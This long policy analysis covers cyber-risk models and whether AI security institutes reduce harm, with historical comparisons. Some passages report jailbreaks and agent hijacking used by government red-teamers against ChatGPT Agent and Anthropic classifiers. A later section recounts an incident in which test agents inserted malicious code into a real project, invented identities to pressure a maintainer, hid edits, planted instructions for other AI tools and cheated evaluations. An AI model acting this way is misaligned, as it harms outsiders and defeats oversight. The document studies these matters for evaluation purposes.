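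In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of this kind, covering attacks from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They split p into a probability for each stage of an attack, and asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could pass particular tests of hacking skill. The estimated risk was higher in seven of the nine models when attackers had AI at the level of October 2025.

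AI reduced the estimated risk in the other two models, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, but that result is doubtful. The estimates for most of the models came from a language model that played five kinds of cybersecurity expert. It suggested that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but it also gave narrower ranges than the baseline estimates, which by itself lowered the averages. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one model, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, and in places they expected an increase in risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

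Small disagreements about each factor can produce a large disagreement about the total harm, because the factors are multiplied together. Suppose 1,000 criminals each make ten attempts a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $200,000, for a yearly loss of $20m. If AI increases all four factors by half, the yearly loss rises by $81m. If it increases them by a quarter, the loss rises by only $29m.

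The method is most informative when one step of an attack is much harder than the others, and evaluators then learn most by testing that step. For example, if an attack has three steps with 90%, 90% and 1% chances of success, it works 0.81% of the time. An AI that made both easy steps certain to succeed would increase this to 1%, while one that raised the hard step's chance to 10% would increase it to 8.1%.

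In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) apply this idea to worms, which are programs that spread by themselves and, in this case, destroy or lock data. The hard step is writing an "elite exploit", attack code that works on widely used software without the user doing anything. They asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write such an exploit within three months. The answers imply that the expected damage from the first major worm attack would rise by roughly $1bn to $10bn a year.

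That range assumes that anyone can download the AI and that it has no safeguards. If the chance of this in a given year is 20%, the expected increase is $0.2bn to $2bn. Each round of the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents, all of whom answered before Anthropic announced Mythos. The median expert expected AI to reach the required level in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates too late.

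AI also helps defenders, so a model that holds defences constant will overstate the harm. Halstead and Righetti think AI will probably increase the danger from worms for the first few weeks or months, while users are still installing patches. The longer-term effect is unclear, because companies can use the same tools to fix flaws before releasing their software.

### Averages that depend on one event

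Only two data-damaging worms since 2009 have cost $1bn or more. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry cost about $1bn and NotPetya about $10bn, both in 2017. That averages roughly $0.7bn a year over the period, or about $60m without NotPetya. WannaCry's code contained an accidental off switch that stopped it within hours. If WannaCry had done $100bn of damage instead, which Halstead and Righetti consider plausible for a worst case, the two worms' average would be close to $7bn a year.

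More years of data solve this problem only slowly. Suppose ordinary incidents cost $100m every year, and each year also has a 1% chance of a $100bn disaster. The true average annual cost is $1.1bn. About 90% of decades will contain no disaster, and an estimate based on one of those will be $100m, an eleventh of the true average. An estimate based on a decade with one disaster will be $10.1bn, about nine times the true average.

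Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, took this problem to its extreme in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). His "dismal theorem" concerns how much a society should give up today for one more guaranteed unit of consumption in the future:

M = β E[(c₁/c₀)^(−η)]

Here c₀ is consumption today and c₁ is uncertain future consumption. E means the average over all possible futures, and β discounts for delay. As in Martin and Pindyck's model, η sets how much more an extra unit of consumption is worth to poorer people. Very poor futures therefore count heavily. If η is 2, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much when consumption has fallen to a tenth of today's level.

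The table multiplies the value of that unit by the probability of each future. The probability of the mildest collapse is 1% in both cases.

| Future consumption, % of today's | Value of an extra unit | Contribution to M if each worse step is 10 times less likely | Contribution to M if each worse step is 1,000 times less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01 |

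When the probability falls only tenfold at each step, the contributions keep growing and M is infinite. Statisticians call this a fat tail. Weitzman showed that having limited data about how variable the future is can be enough to produce a fat tail, because people cannot rule out swings far larger than any they have seen. This reasoning applies to AI at least as well as to the climate.

William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat and the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. People accept small risks of death for modest gains, which suggests that this value has a limit. Pindyck made a similar point the same year and showed that, with such a limit, a thin tail can sometimes justify more spending than a fat one.

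Weitzman anticipated part of this objection and set a minimum level of consumption, but the answer then depends on that minimum, and nobody has the data to choose it. In the tenfold case, stopping at 1% of today's consumption gives a total of 11, and stopping at 0.1% gives 111.

John Horowitz and Andreas Lange pointed out in 2014 that M is the value of only the first guaranteed unit of future consumption. Once a society has set something aside for the worst future, the next unit is worth less, so an infinite M does not mean that it should spend everything. The theorem is also a poor guide to an AI institution's budget because a testing centre cannot guarantee anyone consumption after a collapse. It may lower the probability of a collapse, but the theorem does not cover the size of that reduction.

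Weitzman's argument is still a good reason to distrust any single figure for expected loss. An analyst can report the estimate under several assumptions about how fast probability falls as disasters get larger, and show how much of the total comes from events nobody has observed.

### Harm that AI did not add

The largest avoidable mistake is to blame AI for harm that would have happened without it. Suppose AI raises the yearly cost of cybercrime from $500bn to $600bn, and a testing programme prevents 5% of the increase, a benefit of $5bn. Applying the 5% to the whole $600bn gives $30bn, which is six times too much. Britain's share by GDP would be about $156m on the correct calculation and $940m on the other. A body like AISI, which costs about $88m a year, would then appear to return more than ten times its cost instead of less than twice.

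Even the cost of AI-assisted crime overstates the avoidable harm, because some of that crime would have happened without AI. If fraudsters who use chatbots would have stolen half as much with email templates and phone calls, AI added only half of their victims' losses.

Some estimates of the cost of cybercrime include activities that most people would not call cybercrime. *Is cybercrime really costing trillions per year?*, a forum discussion, breaks down a widely cited 2018 estimate of $1.5tn. Illegal online markets account for $800bn of it, including drug markets that testing AI models will do little to close. Corporate espionage accounts for another $500bn. Excluding both leaves about $200bn.

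Adding estimates from different methods can also count the same loss twice. A worm attack that hits businesses will appear in a cybercrime survey, so adding an expected loss from worms to the $500bn may double-count it. Similarly, an insurer's payout and its customer's loss are the same money. The GovAI study halves its total for security spending because some of that money pays for clean-up costs it has already counted, but the fraction is an assumption.

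### Data that would narrow the range

Governments could learn a lot by requiring companies to report what incidents cost. California's SB 53 already makes large AI developers report critical safety incidents to the state, but they do not have to include the loss. A more useful rule would require companies to report staff time, payments to contractors, lost revenue and harm to customers soon after the incident, and again a year later, when they know what they have recovered. They would also report what the AI did that the attacker could not easily have done without it. Companies would list near misses separately, along with the number of tests or hours of use in which they could have occurred.

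Companies may still conceal incidents, and many victims will never know that AI was involved. Random surveys avoid the problem of concealment. In the UK survey, about 6.9% of businesses had suffered some harm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% rise in that share from one year to the next, the government would need answers from about 5,800 businesses each year, under three times the present number. In practice it would need somewhat more responses, because the survey deliberately samples some kinds of business more than others. A survey of this size would reveal a change in how often attacks do harm, but it would not prove that AI caused the change.

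Lukosiute and colleagues suggest evidence that would help show whether AI caused the harm, such as traces of AI-written code in malware, criminals' discussions of AI tools and changes in whom fraud gangs hire. A standing panel would use this evidence to judge whether AI had increased a given type of crime by, say, 20%. They also want comparable surveys in more countries, which would reduce the reliance on scaling British and American figures by GDP.

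Forecasters could help by answering questions whose answers will soon be known. Each year, a government could ask them how likely it is that an AI-assisted attack will cost more than $1bn in the next twelve months, rather than asking only about extinction by 2100. It could publish in advance how it will measure the cost, then use mandatory loss reports to determine what happened. This would let it begin to check whether events that forecasters call 5% likely happen about one time in twenty.

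## Whether AI security institutions reduce harm

An AI testing body prevents some harm when it finds a dangerous flaw, someone acts on the finding, and an attacker would otherwise have exploited the flaw.

### From finding a flaw to preventing harm

Suppose a testing body has a 60% chance of finding each serious flaw in the systems it examines. If it finds one, there is a 50% chance that the developer fixes it. If the flaw had stayed open, there is a 40% chance that an attacker would have exploited it. The expected number of prevented exploitations for each serious flaw is

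0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12

Out of 100 such flaws, the body finds 60 and developers fix 30 of those. Attackers would have exploited 12 of the 30, or 40%. That rate has to apply to the fixed flaws rather than to all flaws. If most of the fixed flaws are obscure ones that took experts weeks to discover, the true rate could be much lower.

Each step also needs an estimate of what would have happened without the institution. The developer might have found the flaw itself a little later, in which case the public test only leads to an earlier fix. If an unfixed flaw has a 40% chance of being exploited within a year and the developer would have fixed it after three months, the test removes only the risk in those three months, about 12%. The developer might also have been about to replace the faulty safeguard. An attacker who can't use one flaw may succeed with another, or with a different company's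 model.

The table applies these doubts one after another to 100 serious flaws a year, and compares the result with AISI's annual budget of £66m.

| Assumption, added to those above it | Exploitations prevented a year | Average loss from each that would cover £66m |
|---|---|---|
| The simple chain | 12 | £5.5m |
| Developers would have fixed half of the flaws in time without help | 6 | £11m |
| Half of the blocked attackers succeed another way | 3 | £22m |
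| Attackers would have exploited 10% of the flaws, not 40% | 0.75 | £88m |

All the inputs are invented, and finding flaws need not repay AISI's whole budget, because AISI also does research and advises ministers. But no row is absurd, and each prevented exploitation would have to be worth 16 times as much in the last row as in the first.

### What developers say they fixed

The best evidence on the first two steps comes from accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on 12 September 2025 about their work with the two institutes.

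OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf, by attacking it. CAISI found two flaws but at first thought attackers couldn't use them because OpenAI's other protections would block them. It then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and this attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

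This case is strong evidence that AI security institutions can get flaws fixed, because the product was already on the market, OpenAI's own tests had missed the flaws, and OpenAI repaired them almost immediately. It is much less clear whether an attacker would have found them, since the attack took specialists in both cybersecurity and AI agents, and OpenAI doesn't estimate how likely that was.

AISI worked on the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping people make biological weapons. From May 2025 it sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some led to changes in the product, some to better enforcement of OpenAI's rules, and some to further training of the classifiers that screen for harmful content. OpenAI does not say how many reports led to each.

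Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) contains similar examples. Government testers got past an early classifier by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material. They also encoded the harmful exchange to create a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. Anthropic redesigned the safeguards instead of blocking only that method. A redesign can stop attacks that nobody has tried yet, so counting it as one fixed flaw would understate its value.

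The testers had help that criminals lack. OpenAI gave AISI models without some of their guardrails, let it read the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. OpenAI accepts that some of the failures would have been much harder for malicious users to discover. Towards the end of the testing, developing a universal attack triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary attacker before the attack was complete. Privileged access therefore makes testers more likely to find flaws, including some that an attacker would have been less likely to exploit.

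Besides the governments' testing, OpenAI had three other campaigns that totaled more than 5,000 hours, and Anthropic pays members of the public who report flaws. Anthropic thinks specialist teams find subtler problems than the public does, which is plausible. But neither company reports how many of the governments' findings other testers also made.

Most of the evidence also comes from the two companies themselves, which benefit from good relations with governments. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, cites their posts as proof of concrete improvements. The fixes are probably real, since the companies have little reason to invent embarrassing flaws. OpenAI also claims that the work increased the adoption of AI, but it gives no figures.

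Fixes to AI safeguards may not last. In February 2026, AISI published an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Earlier fixes had probably forced attackers to spend more time and resources, but a skilled team could still get through.

Both companies describe changes to safeguards, but neither mentions public tests delaying or stopping a release. Within government, CAISI could most easily change purchasing decisions. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* announced an agreement to support testing for USAi, a platform through which federal agencies obtain AI tools. If a test led an agency to reject an insecure model, the rejection could be recorded as a changed decision.

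### Findings that no developer can simply fix

Much of AISI's work measures what models can do, and developers can't patch a dangerous ability as they would a flaw. AISI has tested more than 30 models, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT (2026). AISI's best-known results of 2026 come from cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into.

One cyber range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, was the first model to finish the range. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles,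 which no model could solve before April 2025.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then completed the same range in two of ten attempts. By May, AISI was reporting three successes in ten for GPT-5.5 and six in ten for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which also completed a second range that no earlier model had completed. Ten attempts are too few to compare models precisely. Two models that each had a 45% chance of success per attempt would differ by at least three successes over ten attempts about a quarter of the time.

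The results show that the models can attack small, weakly defended networks once they have gained access. But the test ranges had no defenders, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI says it can't be sure Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

Nobody has measured how much these findings reduced harm. AISI advised organisations to install security updates, control access to their systems and keep good logs. If 2,000 British organisations followed the advice, and each lowered its yearly chance of a £500,000 breach by one percentage point, the benefit would be £10m a year, but nobody has counted how many acted on it. Even a count would have to be compared with an estimate of how many would have acted without AISI. Anthropic had itself warned that Mythos was dangerous and, as Epoch AI notes, started an initiative worth more than $100m to secure important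 software, so many organisations would have heard the warning anyway.

Epoch AI also reports a sceptical argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many cyber tests, yet no catastrophe followed its launch. This is weak evidence in either direction. The test networks may be far easier to attack than real ones, but OpenAI's safeguards may also have worked, or defenders may have used the warning well. A catastrophe was unlikely in any given few months anyway.

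Some findings are useful mainly because they show how long defenders have to prepare. In July 2026, AISI estimated that recent models anyone can download perform about as well at cyberattacks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A bank that sees a new ability in a closed model therefore has perhaps half a year before attackers can run something similar without safeguards. The estimate prevents harm only if the bank uses that time to take precautions it would not otherwise have taken.

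### Access and staff

OpenAI and Anthropic describe their cooperation as voluntary. A developer that dislikes a result could give less access next time, and a developer that refuses to take part may be the one that most needs testing. If cooperating companies account for 60% of serious flaws, the 0.12 in the first example falls to 0.072 when averaged over all serious flaws.

The institutes don't need permission to test a downloadable model. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, and the two institutes jointly assessed another downloadable model, Kimi K3, in July. But the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, so the second step of the chain rarely happens, though the tests can still help buyers and defenders.

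Even a cooperative developer decides what to show and what to fix. Anthropic gave the testers lists of known weaknesses and live scores from its classifiers, and OpenAI built special versions of its systems for AISI. An institute that relies on such help has a reason not to offend the companies that provide it. There is some evidence so far that AISI resists this pressure. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

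The effect of staff turnover is harder to judge because neither institute seems to publish figures on how long staff stay. AISI had just over 30 researchers in May 2024 and now has more than 100 technical staff, so most are fairly new even if nobody has left. AISI says its director is an interim appointment. Some of the stopgaps the Institute for Progress lists for CAISI, such as temporary assignments and staff on loan from other agencies, would guarantee more turnover.

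If a quarter of the testers leave each year and each replacement needs six months to become useful, the institute loses an eighth of its testing time. If its chance of finding a flaw falls in proportion, the expected number of prevented exploitations drops from 0.12 to 0.105. The loss could be much larger in a small team. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent needed two kinds of expertise, so one resignation might have prevented it.

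Testers who leave an AI security institution for an AI company take useful knowledge with them and may improve the company's own tests. But the hope of getting such a job gives testers a reason to be lenient with companies that might hire them.

### Harm that the tests can cause

An institute that handles dangerous models can cause accidents itself, and AISI came close in July 2026. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI was comparing an old cyber range with a new one by running seven models a total of 122 times. The agents had open internet access, and the developers' filters against cyber misuse were off. This was common practice because evaluators want to know the most a model can do.

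On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project on GitHub. It had researched the volunteers who maintained the project and invented several identities to pressure one volunteer into accepting the code. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless.

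Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions. They sent harmful files to real people and planted instructions for other companies' AI tools to pick up. One agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

The maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who received suspicious code opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but admits the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people being careful. It stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, about three days after the behaviour began.

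Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) included unsanctioned actions, compared with one in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are poor guides to ordinary use because some agents had faulty instructions that made the task seem impossible by legitimate means, nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone, and the runs were not independent once agents began to reuse each other's work.

Even rare accidents of this kind could be costly. If AISI ran ten risky sets of tests a year, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting malicious code into widely used software and causing £1bn of damage, the expected cost would be £10m a year, or 15% of AISI's budget. Better controls could reduce this expected cost at a modest price. AISI is now restricting internet access in its cyber ranges and introducing monitoring that can block an agent during a test. It also plans an independent review by METR, a non-profit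 that evaluates AI models.

AISI had some warning. In April it found that an agent in one of its test environments could name the institute and identify one of its operators. On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, it reported that models had cheated in all its cyber evaluations. AISI concedes that it did not reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

The incident also produced information. AISI described it as the first time such autonomy and deception had appeared so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. Two months later, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra for the same behaviour in simulations. That test gave developers a comparable warning without endangering strangers, so most of the risk in July was unnecessary. But AISI might not have thought to run the simulations if the incident had not happened.

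Other organisations also bear less dramatic burdens. GitHub had to help remove what the agents left behind. OpenAI learned of the incident on 3 August, six days after AISI discovered it, and promised to bring developers, evaluators and national institutes together to agree on safer practices. Routine testing also takes up companies' time. If three developers each assigned five engineers to work with the institutes, the cost would be $5.25m a year at the $350,000 that the Institute for Progress allows for a government specialist. The true figure would probably be higher, because company engineers usually earn more.

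Publishing an attack method is also risky because, even if the developer has fixed its own safeguards, the method might still work on a competitor's model.

### No official benefit-cost ratio

Neither the British nor the American government appears to have published a benefit-cost ratio for its institute, or a business case that would allow outsiders to calculate one.

The British department's annual report is closer to a list of activities. DSIT, which has set aside £240m for AISI, names the publication of the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* as a key achievement of the year. AISI falls under an objective called "technology you can trust", and the only indicator for that objective is the share of adults who report seeing potentially harmful material online, which does not depend on AISI's work. That share fell from 68% to 66% between 2024 and 2025.

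The department measures results where that is easier. According to the same report, Consult, an AI tool that analyses responses to public consultations, saved £200,000 and 2,418 hours of staff time on three consultations.

Outside scrutiny has not filled the gap. *Science and innovation*, from Britain's National Audit Office, lists the office's work on the subject. This includes an audit of the department's accounts for 2025–26, but that checks whether the figures are right, not whether AISI was worth the money. The minister Kanishka Narayan answered a parliamentary question from February 2026 about whether current methods of modelling the risks of advanced AI were adequate. The reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opens with AISI's purpose and its work with companies.

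The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, has looked at AI more broadly. GAO's *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025) identified 94 AI requirements that apply across the government. The list shows what agencies have to do, but not whether CAISI prevents harm. A full appraisal of CAISI would also need to cover more than security, because the five aims that NIST (2026) lists for it include helping American AI spread at home and abroad.

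The lack of a ratio doesn't mean that the institutes are poor value. A precise figure based on guesses about all three steps would be worse than none. But both governments could publish a break-even range with their evidence for each step, and they already have suitable methods. APO's *Government of the United Kingdom* records that Britain updated the Magenta Book, its guide to evaluating policies, in May 2026. GovCIO Media's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards* describes a NIST proposal to judge AI standards with a "theory of change", an account of how an activity should lead to a result, which lets researchers check each stage. NIST could apply the same idea to CAISI's tests.

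### Measures that could test effectiveness

The simplest measure is the time from finding a flaw to fixing it, such as OpenAI's one business day. An institute could improve its results by reporting only easy flaws, and a company could improve its own by blocking the testers' exact attack while leaving close variants open. The measure could also make good work look bad, since Anthropic's redesign must have taken longer than a quick patch. OpenAI expects its own models to find increasingly complex bugs in other people's software, and these may take longer to resolve. Timing should start with the first report and stop only when a different team has tried variants of the attack, and the institute should publish separate results for each level of severity.

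Independent rediscovery rates would help with the first counterfactual. Before a release, the institute and the developer could each test the same safeguards and lodge their findings with a third party before comparing them. Suppose the institute finds 20 flaws, the developer finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The developer would have missed only eight of the institute's 20. If the two searches were independent, the total number of flaws would be about

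20 × 30 / 12 = 50

Together the two teams found 38 flaws, so about 12 remain. The real number is probably higher, because flaws that are easy for one team to find tend to be easy for the other.

A developer that wanted the institute to look useful could search less thoroughly for flaws, and one that resented it could pad its list with vague entries and claim it already knew about everything the institute found. The institute could raise its score by looking for strange flaws that no one else would find. Attackers wouldn't find them either, so a low rediscovery rate suggests a benefit only if the flaws are also dangerous.

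Developers could test the last step with their own records. After fixing a flaw, a company could count how many accounts later try the same attack. If nobody tries it in a year, the fix probably prevented little. An institute that publishes the attack would inflate the count by inspiring people to try it, and the company could also inflate it by including researchers' harmless experiments. The count would be more reliable if it covered only attempts made before publication and someone outside the company checked a sample of them.

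To measure whether a test affects decisions, officials could record their plans before they see the result, and an independent body could compare those plans with what they do afterwards. Officials might exaggerate their original plans to make the test seem influential, or count trivial changes. False alarms also change decisions, so more changes are not always better. The independent body would need to judge a year later whether each change had been an improvement. It should also record cases where a sound result gave officials good reason to keep to their plan.

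The strongest evidence would come from choosing at random which products to test. AISI can't examine every product, so it could list 20 forthcoming features that it considers equally important, test ten chosen at random, and count the serious flaws that outsiders later report in each group. Chance would be an unlikely explanation for 40 reports in the untested group and 20 in the tested group, but it could easily explain ten and five. A developer could spoil the comparison by working harder on the features AISI left out, so it shouldn't learn which ones they are until AISI has finished testing.

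## What earlier security and preparedness spending returned

AI security institutions are about three years old, too young for anyone to know what they will return. Governments have been paying in advance for protection against terrorists, pandemics, hackers and asteroids for much longer, and some of those programmes, including some failures, have left enough evidence to judge what they returned.

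### Counterterrorism after 2001

Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, estimate that by 2009 American governments were spending $75bn a year more on domestic security than in 2001, after inflation. The increase had no planned end. They put the total over the decade at more than $1tn, including private spending and indirect costs such as airport delays.

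To find out what would justify the extra $75bn, they assumed that the security already in place in 2001, together with a more watchful public, removed 50% of the risk from terrorism, and that the new spending removed another 45%. They consider both figures generous to the new spending. For attacks that each cause $100m of damage, the break-even formula gives

$75bn / ($100m × 0.45) = 1,667 attacks a year

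On Mueller and Stewart's assumptions, 1,667 attacks would succeed each year if the country had no protection at all. The new spending would stop 45% of them, or 750, which is about two a day. Mueller and Stewart instead describe all 1,667 as attacks that the new measures would have to stop, which is more than four a day. The table makes the same correction for other sizes of attack.

| Loss from each attack | Attacks with no protection | Attacks the new spending must stop | Attacks that still succeed |
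|---|---|---|---|
| $100m (a car bomb in a busy place) | 1,667 a year | 750 a year | 83 a year |
| $5bn (the London bombings of 2005) | 33 a year | 15 a year | 5 every three years |
| $200bn (11 September 2001) | 5 every six years | 3 every eight years | 1 every 24 years |
| $5tn (a nuclear bomb in Manhattan) | 1 every 30 years | 1 every 67 years | 1 every 600 years |

Defenders of the spending can reply that deterrence is hard to measure. A plotter who sees the airport scanners and gives up leaves no record, so a low number of attacks might be a sign of success. Mueller and Stewart accept this possibility, but they calculate that the measures would have to prevent more than 3,000 deaths a year for the underlying risk to approach the level that safety regulators usually call unacceptable. They say that the plots uncovered in the United States since 2001 would have killed far fewer people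 than that even if all of them had succeeded.

The last column of the table can also be checked against the record. If security removed 95% of the risk, the other 5% would still have shown up as attacks, but the United States did not suffer anything like 83 attacks a year on the scale of a large car bomb. Either the protection was almost perfect or that many attacks were never coming. This check doesn't work for the largest attacks, because even at a rate of one every 24 years, there is a 66% chance of a decade without one. The record is therefore strong evidence against spending $75bn a year to stop small attacks, but weak evidence about whether it was worth spending to stop another 11 September. An AI security institution that justifies its budget by pointing to frequent, moderately costly incidents can expect a similar check within a few years.

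Mueller and Stewart also use insurance prices. In 2009 the typical terrorism premium for a $303m property was $9,541 a year, which implies that insurers put the chance of an attack on it below 1 in 30,000. But the premium reflects the risk with the security in place, and the government had agreed to share the largest losses, so it can't show how high the risk would have been without the spending.

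### Cockpit doors and air marshals

Parts of a security budget can bring good returns even when the return on the whole budget is poor. In a 2008 paper on aviation security, Mueller and Stewart compared two ways of stopping hijackers. Strengthening cockpit doors cost about $40m a year, or an estimated $800,000 per life saved. Air marshals, armed officers who travel among the passengers, cost about $900m a year, or an estimated $180m per life saved.

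These figures imply that the doors save 50 lives a year and the marshals five. Both numbers are estimates that depend on how likely Mueller and Stewart thought each measure was to stop a hijacking. But even if those estimates were far off, the doors would still cost less per life saved. To match them, the marshals would have to save 1,125 people a year, the same as preventing an attack like 11 September every two or three years. A door protects every flight its aircraft makes, whereas marshals can travel on only a small share of flights.

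The calculation left out a harm that the doors later made possible. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing 150 people. The captain could not get back in to stop him because the door was built to keep hijackers out. This does not overturn the case for the doors, but it shows that a seemingly simple measure can create new risks.

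### Vaccine factories built in advance

Most of the delay in vaccinating the world against Covid came from expanding production, not from developing the vaccines. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) estimate what the world would gain by building vaccine factories before a pandemic in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*.

One estimate of pandemic losses starts with the 271 epidemics since 1600 for which historians have both the duration and the death toll. These show how often an epidemic turns out to be large, while data from the last 20 years show how often epidemics of any size now occur. Together, the two sets of data imply about a 1% chance each year of a pandemic at least as severe as Covid. Adding up deaths (at $1.3m a life, a worldwide average), lost output and lost schooling gives an expected loss of $712bn a year, nearly three-quarters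 of it from deaths.

A proposed pandemic vaccine programme would cost $60bn up front and $5bn a year afterwards. It would let the world vaccinate 70% of its population within six months, about seven months sooner than if governments waited for a pandemic before investing.

| Present value, $bn | Build in advance | Wait for the pandemic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 785 | 246 | 539 |
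| Costs, after rental income | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| Net benefits | 735 | 231 | 504 |

Each extra dollar spent preparing before a pandemic returns about $15. The comparison is demanding because it assumes that governments that wait will still expand production as fast as possible once a pandemic begins, before they know which vaccines work. Waiting would be the better choice only if pandemics were less than a twentieth as likely as estimated. The United States would gain $61bn by running its own programme, even if no other country took part.

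The costs in the table are lower than the $60bn up-front investment because Glennerster and colleagues assume that the factories' owners recover 70% of the cost by renting them to drug companies between pandemics. The United States had already tried something similar and found almost no demand for the space.

### What happened to the reserve factories

During the 2009 flu pandemic, American vaccines reached most people after the virus had spread. In response, the federal health department set up three reserve sites in 2012 that were supposed to produce vaccines quickly in an emergency and help drug companies in the meantime. According to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), the government spent about $400m building and equipping them.

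Keeping one such site ready costs $30m to $60m a year. Before Covid, the department's orders with the three sites totalled about $4m a year. A 2018 review found that two of the sites were using none of their available capacity and the third was using 7%. Drug companies stayed away partly because the government could push them out in an emergency, which was the purpose of the sites. Officials wanted money to keep the sites working, but the department's budgets for 2018 to 2020 did not include it.

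When Covid arrived, the government paid more than $750m to reserve space at the two sites still in the programme. Their staff had little practice at large-scale production. The Baltimore site, run by Emergent BioSolutions, stopped production for about three months in 2021 after one vaccine contaminated another. A congressional investigation blamed poor conditions at the site for the destruction of about 400m doses, according to Maryland Matters' *Congressional Report*. The health department announced the end of the programme in 2022. As of early 2023, its replacement had no lasting funding either.

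This experience lowers the estimated return on the global programme. If the factories earned no rent, building in advance would cost roughly $140bn extra instead of $35bn, and each dollar would return a little under $4 instead of $15. That is still a very good return, and the programme would break even if the factories delivered about a quarter of the expected benefit. But an idle factory may deliver none. Glennerster and colleagues partly foresaw this, and recommend monitoring the reserved space to check that it still works and writing contracts that encourage owners to make other vaccines there.

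They also reported that companies were already closing some of the capacity built for Covid. The US government then cut its support for new vaccines too. Healthbeat's *In axing mRNA contracts, Trump delivers another blow to U.S. biosecurity* (2025) reports the cancellation of $766m in contracts to develop mRNA vaccines against pandemic flu. Two months later, the health department began to wind down 22 mRNA projects, worth nearly $500m according to Bloomberg Law's *HHS Cancels mRNA Vaccine Projects Worth About $500 Million* (2025). These contracts paid for research and development, not factories. Fading attention doesn't fully explain the decision, because the department said the vaccines did not work against respiratory infections. But a change in government policy can damage an investment meant to last decades as much as neglect can.

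A testing institute is less likely to fall idle than a reserve factory, because AI companies release new models every few months, which keeps its staff in practice. The risk is greater for capacity that a government would use only in an emergency, such as the reserve of private-sector AI experts that Winter and Bullock propose. Without regular exercises and a budget for them, those experts could face an emergency having never worked together.

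AI also has no record of past disasters comparable to the 271 epidemics. The $15 return may be too high, but Glennerster and colleagues could at least start from how often real disasters have occurred.

### Removing fake websites

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, runs a programme called Active Cyber Defence. One of its services finds malicious websites and asks their hosts to remove them. Holyrood's *National Cyber Security Centre programme prevents millions of cyber attacks* reports that the average time to remove a site imitating the British government fell from 42 hours to 10, and that Britain's share of the world's phishing attacks fell from 5.3% in June 2016 to 3.1% in November 2017.

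The removal time is the better measure because Britain's share of phishing also depends on how much phishing is hosted in other countries. If phishing worldwide grew by 71% over those 17 months, the number of attacks hosted in Britain did not fall. Scammers could also have moved their sites to foreign hosts and kept deceiving the same British victims.

Removal time can still overstate the benefit of taking fake sites down faster, because scammers send most of their messages at the start. If half of a site's potential victims arrive in the first ten hours, half of the rest in the next ten, and so on, cutting the site's life from 42 hours to 10 spares 47% of its victims. If they arrived at a steady rate, the same cut would spare 76%.

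The number of removals is harder still to interpret. The fifth annual edition of NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence* counts 2.7m malicious campaigns taken down in 2021, almost four times as many as in 2020. Most of the rise came from one type of target, mail servers that send extortion messages. In 2022 the count fell by a third to 1.8m, largely because the service removed fewer of the same servers, according to ITPro's *NCSC neutralizes fewer cyber crime campaigns for first time in six years*. The fall could mean that criminals had given up on the method, or that the service was missing more of the servers. The number of flaws that a testing institute reports finding will be hard to interpret for the same reason.

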